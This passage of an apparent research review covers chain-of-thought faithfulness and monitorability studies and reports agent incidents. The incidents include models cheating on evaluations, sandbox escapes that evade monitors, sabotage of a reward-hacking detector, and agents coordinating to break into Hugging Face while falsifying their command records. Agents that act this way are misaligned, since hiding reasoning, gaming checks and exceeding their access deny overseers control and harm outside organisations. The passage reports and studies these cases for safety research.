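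Young's experiment supports part of Korbak's explanation. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, and a keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Whatever made the models leave the hint out of their answers had much less effect on their chains of thought.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An average over several kinds of hint can hide differences of that size.

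### Rationalisation without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain factual questions. They used pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two names, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" One answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

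Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the first relies on. The model gave the wrong answer to the reverse question in 126 of 200 attempts.

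Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and had 15 leading models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across a group of similar questions, such as all those about which of two books is shorter. Finally, it had to do worse on the version whose right answer went against that lean.

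GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.04%, or two pairs, with reasoning on and limited to 1,024 tokens. With reasoning off, it had 1.84%, which suggests that reasoning accounted for much of the difference.

Some of Claude's improvement may have come from declining to answer. With the 1,024-token limit, at least one of its ten attempts lacked a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. In some cases, the model gave invented reasons where it had previously answered that it lacked the information.

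RLHF can't be the whole cause of such contradictions, because the base model Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate (3.25%) than its chat counterpart, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2.09%).

A contradiction also doesn't prove that a model decided first and reasoned afterwards, because it may recall different facts when the wording changes. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved inconsistent facts alone, such as two release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of a lean toward one answer in a network's internal activity before the reasoning began.

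The smallest rates are somewhat uncertain. Earlier versions of the data gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous. An ambiguous question doesn't always produce an unfaithful pair, but the gap between 0.37% and 0.04% is too small to rank two models with confidence.

A second experiment used problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Arcuschin and colleagues searched correct solutions for plainly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned off, tried a single example, claimed to have examined the problem carefully and stated a general result. For all three companies tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than its non-reasoning counterpart. The researchers concluded that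 a chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

### How both rates can be right

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the influence of a hint in 75% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found the model unfaithful in 0.04% of all their pairs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because for most of those pairs there may have been no hidden influence to report.

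Suppose a hidden bias decides the answer for 10 out of 10,000 ordinary pairs, and the model leaves the bias out of its written reasoning 75% of the time. The rate of unfaithful pairs is then 0.075%, which lies between the figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore omit such influences most of the time and still have a tiny overall rate, as long as they rarely decide its answers.

The counting rules further widen the gap between the rates. A hint counts if it changes a single answer, while a bias meets Arcuschin's conditions only if it changes at least half of the answers, so one that changes a fifth of them would be left out.

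The low rate is reassuring about ordinary factual questions, but it gives little reassurance about cases where someone deliberately plants something in the text a model reads, such as an instruction on a web page. Those cases are closer to Chen's experiment.

### Doubts about the hint measure

Judging whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint is difficult, and different methods give different results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate of acknowledgment was 74.4% using search patterns alone, 82.6% using the same patterns followed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

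The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 97.3% of cases and Claude judged that it did in 53.9%. The panel method accepted an acknowledgment that Claude rejected in 883 of these cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. A model might, for example, write that the professor suggests B, say it will check, and then argue its way to B, which mentions the hint without admitting that the model relied on it.

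Published rates depend on the judge as well as the model, and changing the judge also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen's study, though that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; presented at ACL 2026). They argue that a network's computation is too widely distributed for any short text to describe in full, so a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

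To test this, they took chains of thought that the hint measure had labelled unfaithful and applied other tests. One was a version of Lanham's, which replaces the reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

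They also separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a question $x$ and a chain of thought $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

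Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points, even though that reasoning never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small chat models they tested.

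This is good evidence that the written reasoning had some influence on the answer and wasn't purely an excuse written afterwards. But it does little to help with monitoring, because the reasoning would contain an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of where that argument came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models attempt each question many times. In the best case, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is

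$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, this comes to 89%. A model that omits the hint 87% of the time could therefore produce the same result. A monitor, however, has to judge the attempt that the model acted on. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the small models barely improved on hints in metadata or visual marks. But a $q$ close to zero for those hints would also produce an almost flat line.

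Another weakness of their experiments is that the model used to find mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on cases without any wording from the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) still treats a low rate of hint mentions as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It agrees that a high rate proves much less, because the model may have omitted other influences or written steps that had no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares several measures and concludes that they measure different aspects of faithfulness, so one can't replace another. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that such measures fail where models answer wrongly, which are the answers people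 most need explained.

Nobody can yet fully interpret a network's computation as a process of reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it impossible to measure faithfulness directly.

### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

A monitor may not need a faithful account, as long as the text reveals misbehaviour. *AI in 2025* cites Arcuschin's low rates to support its view that reasoning models are much more monitorable. The view may be right, but consistent answers to questions about rivers and films are weak evidence for it.

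Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure two parts of monitorability: legibility (whether a person can follow the chain of thought) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). They had a language model grade only the chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard problems, since getting a hard problem right implies that the necessary reasoning took place. All five reasoning models they tested scored above 95% on both.

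This fits the necessity argument. But high coverage shows only that the text contains a route to the answer, and the model may have taken another. The experiment also didn't involve models trying to evade a monitor. Necessity doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found cases where models needed their written reasoning to reach an answer, but the reasoning left out important influences.

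Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe one case with evidence for faithfulness but no good evidence for monitorability, and another with the reverse. In the first, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters checked code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern of network activity that accompanied identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. The stated step therefore seemed to have some basis in the model's computation.

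Three OpenAI models then judged the same analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. They gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always choosing the most common grade. All three accepted a claim that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. Human experts rejected the claim as technically wrong.

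In the second example, a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed after a hint from an authority. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so nobody could confirm that the reasoning was faithful. The monitor's success is also weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

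Both examples are limited evidence. The effect of removing the pattern was statistically borderline, and grading a security analysis is much harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat. The distinction doesn't depend on them, though, because a faithful account can be too technical for its reader to follow, and an unfaithful one can still contain a sentence that reveals what the model is doing. A developer who wants to rely on monitoring therefore needs to test the monitor on the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

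### The problem, the methods and the old findings

Lanham's 2022 proposal is a good example of revived research. It assumed that a model's written reasoning would lead to its answer. For chat assistants, this was often untrue on questions they could answer without it. The assumption holds better for reasoning models, at least on hard tasks, and the structure of the transformer helps explain why. By July 2025 the problem was important enough that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about it together in Korbak's paper.

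Researchers also reused the earlier methods, but changed them less than they needed to. Chen's hints are a version of Turpin's biases, and Zaman and Srivastava reused Lanham's dots. Samuel Bowman, Carson Denison, Jared Kaplan, Ethan Perez and Ansh Radhakrishnan worked on both Lanham's 2023 paper and Chen's. These tests mostly measure propensity, because a model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without reasoning. The case for monitoring dangerous agents depends more on necessity, and researchers had to design harder tasks to test that.

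The 2023 finding about model size looks stranded. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes later work in which a model's reliance on its written reasoning depended on the problem's difficulty and on training for reasoning, rather than on size. Large models without that training answered without relying on their written reasoning, much as Lanham's largest chat assistant had. The old result probably still holds for such models, but it is a poor guide to reasoning models.

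Turpin's finding has held up better, since reasoning models also leave out things that changed their answers, though less often. The most useful result from 2023 may be the one about algebra, where Lanham and colleagues suggested that their chat assistant relied on its reasoning because it had trouble solving the problems without it. This is close to the necessity argument that Korbak and colleagues made two years later.

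## Repeated tests of new models: whether written reasoning stays informative

The experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 cover only two models, both from early 2025. Developers who rely on reading chains of thought also need to know whether this will work on the next model, and the most direct way to find out is to repeat the test on each new model. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, both did this with successive models, and the results were reassuring at first but not later.

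### A test of control over written reasoning

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities released CoT-Control, a test of how well a model can change its chain of thought on request. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text. For example, a model may have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason entirely in lowercase. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

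A low score is reassuring because a model that can't keep one harmless word out of its reasoning, even when a user openly asks it to, probably can't keep a harmful plan out either. This evidence is indirect. OpenAI acknowledges in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own, and it treats CoT-Control as an early warning.

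OpenAI ran the test on 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instruction applied to their final output, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, so the failures weren't due to misunderstanding. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

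The Decoder reports a much higher top score, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures are probably right, because OpenAI's upper limit covers only current frontier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among the 13 models that Shivam lists in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, but it was a year old by then.

Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher on control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control, and one small OLMo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by four percentage points at most. Companies were adding reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, so it was reasonable to expect control to stay low.

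### Scores on later models

OpenAI began publishing CoT-Control scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model whose card included a score, scored 0.3% on chains of thought 10,000 characters long, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%. Scores then rose quickly. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared three models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

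The card includes a physics question with an instruction to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in the reasoning. All three models answered the question correctly. Much of GPT-5.5's reasoning was about whether to follow the instruction, and it did not follow it. Sol switched mostly to symbols but never met the requirement, while Astra alternated letter case from the first word.

OpenAI compares chains of similar length because a longer text has more places to slip. Suppose a model has a probability $s$ of following the instruction through any 1,000 tokens, and each stretch is independent of the others. Its chance of following it through $n$ such stretches is

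$$s^n$$

With $s = 0.609$, Astra would succeed 37% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 0.7% of the time at 10,000. Real slips aren't independent, and OpenAI found that Astra can now write some very long chains of thought that satisfy complicated instructions, so the formula probably overstates how quickly Astra's control declines with length.

Comparing the models at equal lengths also understates the change because Astra needs less text, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra is hard to monitor*. If Sol used 2,000 tokens on a problem that Astra solved in 1,000, the formula would give Sol a 2.6% chance of following the instruction throughout, compared with 60.9% for Astra.

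UK AISI ran its own test of control on Sol and Astra before Astra's release and got higher scores for both:

| Measurement | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at 10,000 characters | 0.2% | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | – | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI's own test | – | – | – | 48% | 93% |

The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared fairly within a row, but the range from 0.2% to 93% is not a single trend. The rise OpenAI measured from GPT-5.5 to Astra appears in all three sets of questions it used and all eight types of instruction, and an outside organization also found a rise using a different test.

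### Solving problems without writing anything down

UK AISI also measures how hard a problem a model can solve without visible working. It uses mathematics competition problems and rates their difficulty by how long a strong student would need. A model's "time horizon" is the difficulty at which it solves half the problems. In September the Institute put this at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

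The Institute published its wider results in December. Astra's figure was now about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had exceeded about 6, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The minutes are estimates of difficulty, so they are a poor guide to how long an equally hard task would take in another field. Some of the problems may also have been in Astra's training data, and the Institute acknowledged that this could have inflated its September estimate. If so, the true increase is smaller than the seven- to ninefold one in the two sets of figures.

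In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the Institute report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. They had reason to expect some decline, because *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned of it in May, after interviews with 25 experts. Because that warning came before most of the measurements, it is more persuasive than an explanation made up afterwards.

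### What is driving the change

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This fits the necessity argument, since a better pretrained network may do in one step what took an older one several, and so need the text less often. It would also mean that this part of the decline comes from general progress, which companies are unlikely to give up.

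Инк, a Russian business magazine, describes OpenAI research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that also attributes the drop in monitorability to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computation. The design choice that has attracted the most attention is recurrent depth, which lets a network do more computation before it writes each token. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence rather than to architecture or training pressure on the chain of thought.

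Mowshowitz doubts that greater ability explains all of it. He would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability, not 30. He also notes that control now rises as OpenAI does more reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study found. His estimate is a guess based on earlier models, and the possible leak of test problems could account for some of the excess. But greater ability alone doesn't obviously explain the reversal on reinforcement learning.

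The disagreement matters because OpenAI could drop recurrent depth if it caused much of the damage, though the company would lose whatever ability the technique provides. If better pretraining caused most of the damage, every company will face the same problem as its models improve.

### How the research could be stranded again

Research on reading chains of thought suited reasoning models because the models needed to write to solve hard problems and seemed unable to control what they wrote. The new scores weaken both reasons. Problems that would take a student 30 minutes were far beyond Sol when it didn't write out its reasoning, but Astra solves about half of them, also without writing. On this growing range of tasks, an empty or uninformative chain of thought no longer shows that the model did little reasoning.

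OpenAI's tests already show some of this, even without trying to make the model evade a monitor. They use g-mean², which is the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less. Most of the difference disappeared in Astra's longer chains of thought, but some remained in tests involving health questions and destructive actions.

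That pattern agrees with *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study in which longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The study also reports that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match the performance of a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation. Companies could therefore recover some monitorability by paying for the extra computation, but the expense over millions of requests gives them an obvious reason not to.

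More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The Institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Neither the cause nor the number of records is known, so the result is a warning about only this pairing of monitor and model. The earlier OpenAI study found that monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions.

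If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers can still monitor what a model does, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. OpenAI's monitors scored higher on Astra's actions than on Sol's under ordinary conditions. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, in simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without setting off an action-only monitor in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, code-named Derwent, managed 32%, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

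### Reasons to think it will keep some value

UK AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep it out when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. An agent carrying out a long plan may well write that much.

CoT-Control also measures obedience. If a model alternates capital letters because a user asked it to, that doesn't show it would disguise its reasoning for its own purposes. UK AISI gives the same caveat about its own finding and has no figures for how often this happens in real use. According to Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in some of OpenAI's tests.

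I find this reply convincing about what current models tend to do, but less so about what a developer can safely assume. The March argument was that models couldn't hide their reasoning even if they tried, so it mattered less whether they would try. With control at 60.9%, a developer has to rely more on the model not trying. UK AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, even without an explicit instruction.

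Reading a network's internal activity could make up for part of the loss. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that OpenAI's monitoring now starts with probes that look for patterns in this activity, before other models examine the reasoning and tool use. Combining methods still works on many tests. In November OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. But Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could, for now, still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

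### What a series of scores can show

A single experiment can't show when its result goes out of date. In March, reasoning models could barely control their chains of thought, and The Decoder took the low scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to mean that better reasoning doesn't make models better at hiding it. By September, this was wrong for OpenAI's newest model. Nobody had refuted the March results, which presumably still hold for the 13 models tested. But repeating the test showed that those results had become a poor guide to new models, and roughly when this happened.

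A series of tests also gives some idea of how fast scores are changing. Because percentages can't exceed 100, it helps to convert each score $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. The odds that a model follows the instruction were about 0.017 for GPT-5.5, 0.19 for Sol and 1.56 for Astra, an 11-fold rise followed by an 8-fold one. Another 8-fold rise would bring the score to about 93%. But three models from one company are too few to support a forecast, particularly since the March study had pointed the other way.

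Other companies' models don't follow the same trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had far more control than OpenAI's models of a year later. Mowshowitz suggests that Claude models had more because Anthropic accidentally trained on their chains of thought. If he is right, a high score can come from either a training mistake or a better model, and a comparison across companies would mix the two.

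Testing a series of models also doesn't isolate the cause of a change. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the architecture and the reinforcement learning, and any of these might have raised the score. The test on the OLMo model was better for isolating causes because it followed one model through training, but it was less useful for predicting what would happen to much larger models trained by other methods.

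Even an unchanged test can come to measure something different. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed easier to monitor on two tests, but when the company's researchers read the transcripts, they traced the differences largely to mistakes by the monitor or disagreements with the grader. In one comparison, Sol's lower score came mostly from two missed cases. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

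Most of these scores come from the company that built the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets in April along with the code for g-mean², so outsiders can repeat some of the work, though they still need the reasoning text. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks, and the Institute had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent. For a while, OpenAI also asked the Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the Institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

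The people who run such tests inside a company also depend on it for their jobs. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, who had co-written its announcement of CoT-Control. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, while OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information (Understanding AI, *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*). The dispute is a reason to want scores from testers outside OpenAI as well, though it doesn't cast doubt on the existing ones, which made OpenAI's own model look worse.

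*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a standard indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first broke down. If companies had reported the same indicators at the same lengths from the start, we could tell whether Astra's jump was specific to OpenAI.

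## Incidents with agents and the return of older reinforcement-learning problems

Agents act on files, servers and websites, so they can cause kinds of harm that a chat assistant can't. Researchers had described many of these harms before language models became the field's main approach. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues used a cleaning robot as their main example of an agent that learns by trial and error from a reward. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot might cover its cameras, which is reward hacking. It might cause a side effect that the reward doesn't count, such as knocking over a vase to cross the room faster. Or it might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, which is unsafe exploration.

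A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned such problems into small computer games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), including one about agents that resist interruption. In games like that one, the agent receives a visible reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score that also counts what they care about, such as whether the agent disabled its off switch. They tested two leading learning algorithms, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

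In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, also at DeepMind, began a public list of examples of specification gaming, the company's name for reward hacking. In one entry, a boat in a racing game went in circles hitting the same targets and scored higher than human players without ever finishing the race. The list showed that many different systems behave like this, but it couldn't show how often, because people submit only the failures.

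### Why chat assistants made the list look dated

A chat assistant trained with RLHF writes a reply, receives a score and stops. It does not act in an environment where it could cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase, and a user can interrupt it by closing the window. Reward hacking persisted as reward-model over-optimisation, but the other older reinforcement-learning problems had little relevance to a program that only wrote text.

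*Alignment is not that hard* (sammyboiz, 17 April 2025) argues that classic problems such as corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it or shut it down) are "becoming increasingly irrelevant in practice". It says that people formulated these problems before any model could understand language and intent, and that RLHF now trains models to respond to what users mean. The post describes jailbreaks and deceptive models as serious but solvable engineering problems.

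One commenter on the post agreed that alignment theory could use "a fresh sheet of paper", since most of it came from people who weren't thinking about deep learning. Another replied that nobody had doubted an advanced AI would understand human morality, and that the worry was whether it would care. A third pointed to o3, which OpenAI had released the day before the post. Testers at the research group Transluce had found that an early version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. It once defended its claim that a number divisible by 3 was prime, and blamed a clipboard glitch.

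One pseudonymous post can't show how common this view was. The post's main evidence was how thoughtfully models discuss trolley problems and nuclear brinkmanship. That is some evidence about how a chat assistant answers questions, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do when given a difficult task.

### Cheating on tests

METR measured reward hacking in agents in June 2025. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, o3 cheated in 30.4% of its attempts. On HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 0.7%. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the code that computed its score. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted this behaviour, it answered no all ten times, so it is unlikely that o3 simply misunderstood what the user wanted.

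The editorial to Arb Research's review *AI in 2025* gives rates for o3 of more than 2% on hard but normal tasks and 44% on impossible ones. Across these figures and METR's, the rate for a single model varies by a factor of 60 depending on the task. In a talk also titled *AI in 2025*, Adam Gleave said that engineering teams kept running into the problem despite AI companies' significant efforts to eliminate it.

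The UK government's testers also found models cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope. In the Institute's cybersecurity tests, models have to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that weren't the target.

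More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the rates are minimums.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't discuss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

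The most serious case came from a task that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, though the Institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

The boat that went in circles posed no danger outside its game. An Anthropic experiment published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, suggests that a language model that learns to exploit its reward can be dangerous beyond the task where it learned to do so.

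Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to pretend to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. According to *AI in 2025*, this sabotage would make future cheating easier.

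Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This matches what Betley and colleagues found when the user had asked for insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that rewarded cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to models that companies release. It does make reward hacking a bigger concern than it was in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues could treat it as a fault in one reward that a designer might fix. For a model trained on a lot of text about cheats and liars, learning to cheat can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

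### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant them all to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and a large group went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

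The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

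ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the main board they had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. They had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI ran no such check and they would have received full marks for submitting the answer.

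METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the primary motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), written before the investigation, had reported OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but removing the answers from Hugging Face would have addressed only the search for solutions.

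The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Objections sometimes had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences from a hacked account, although it had probably joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

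The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

### Claude on real networks and websites

Later that month, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It reported a fourth in September. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

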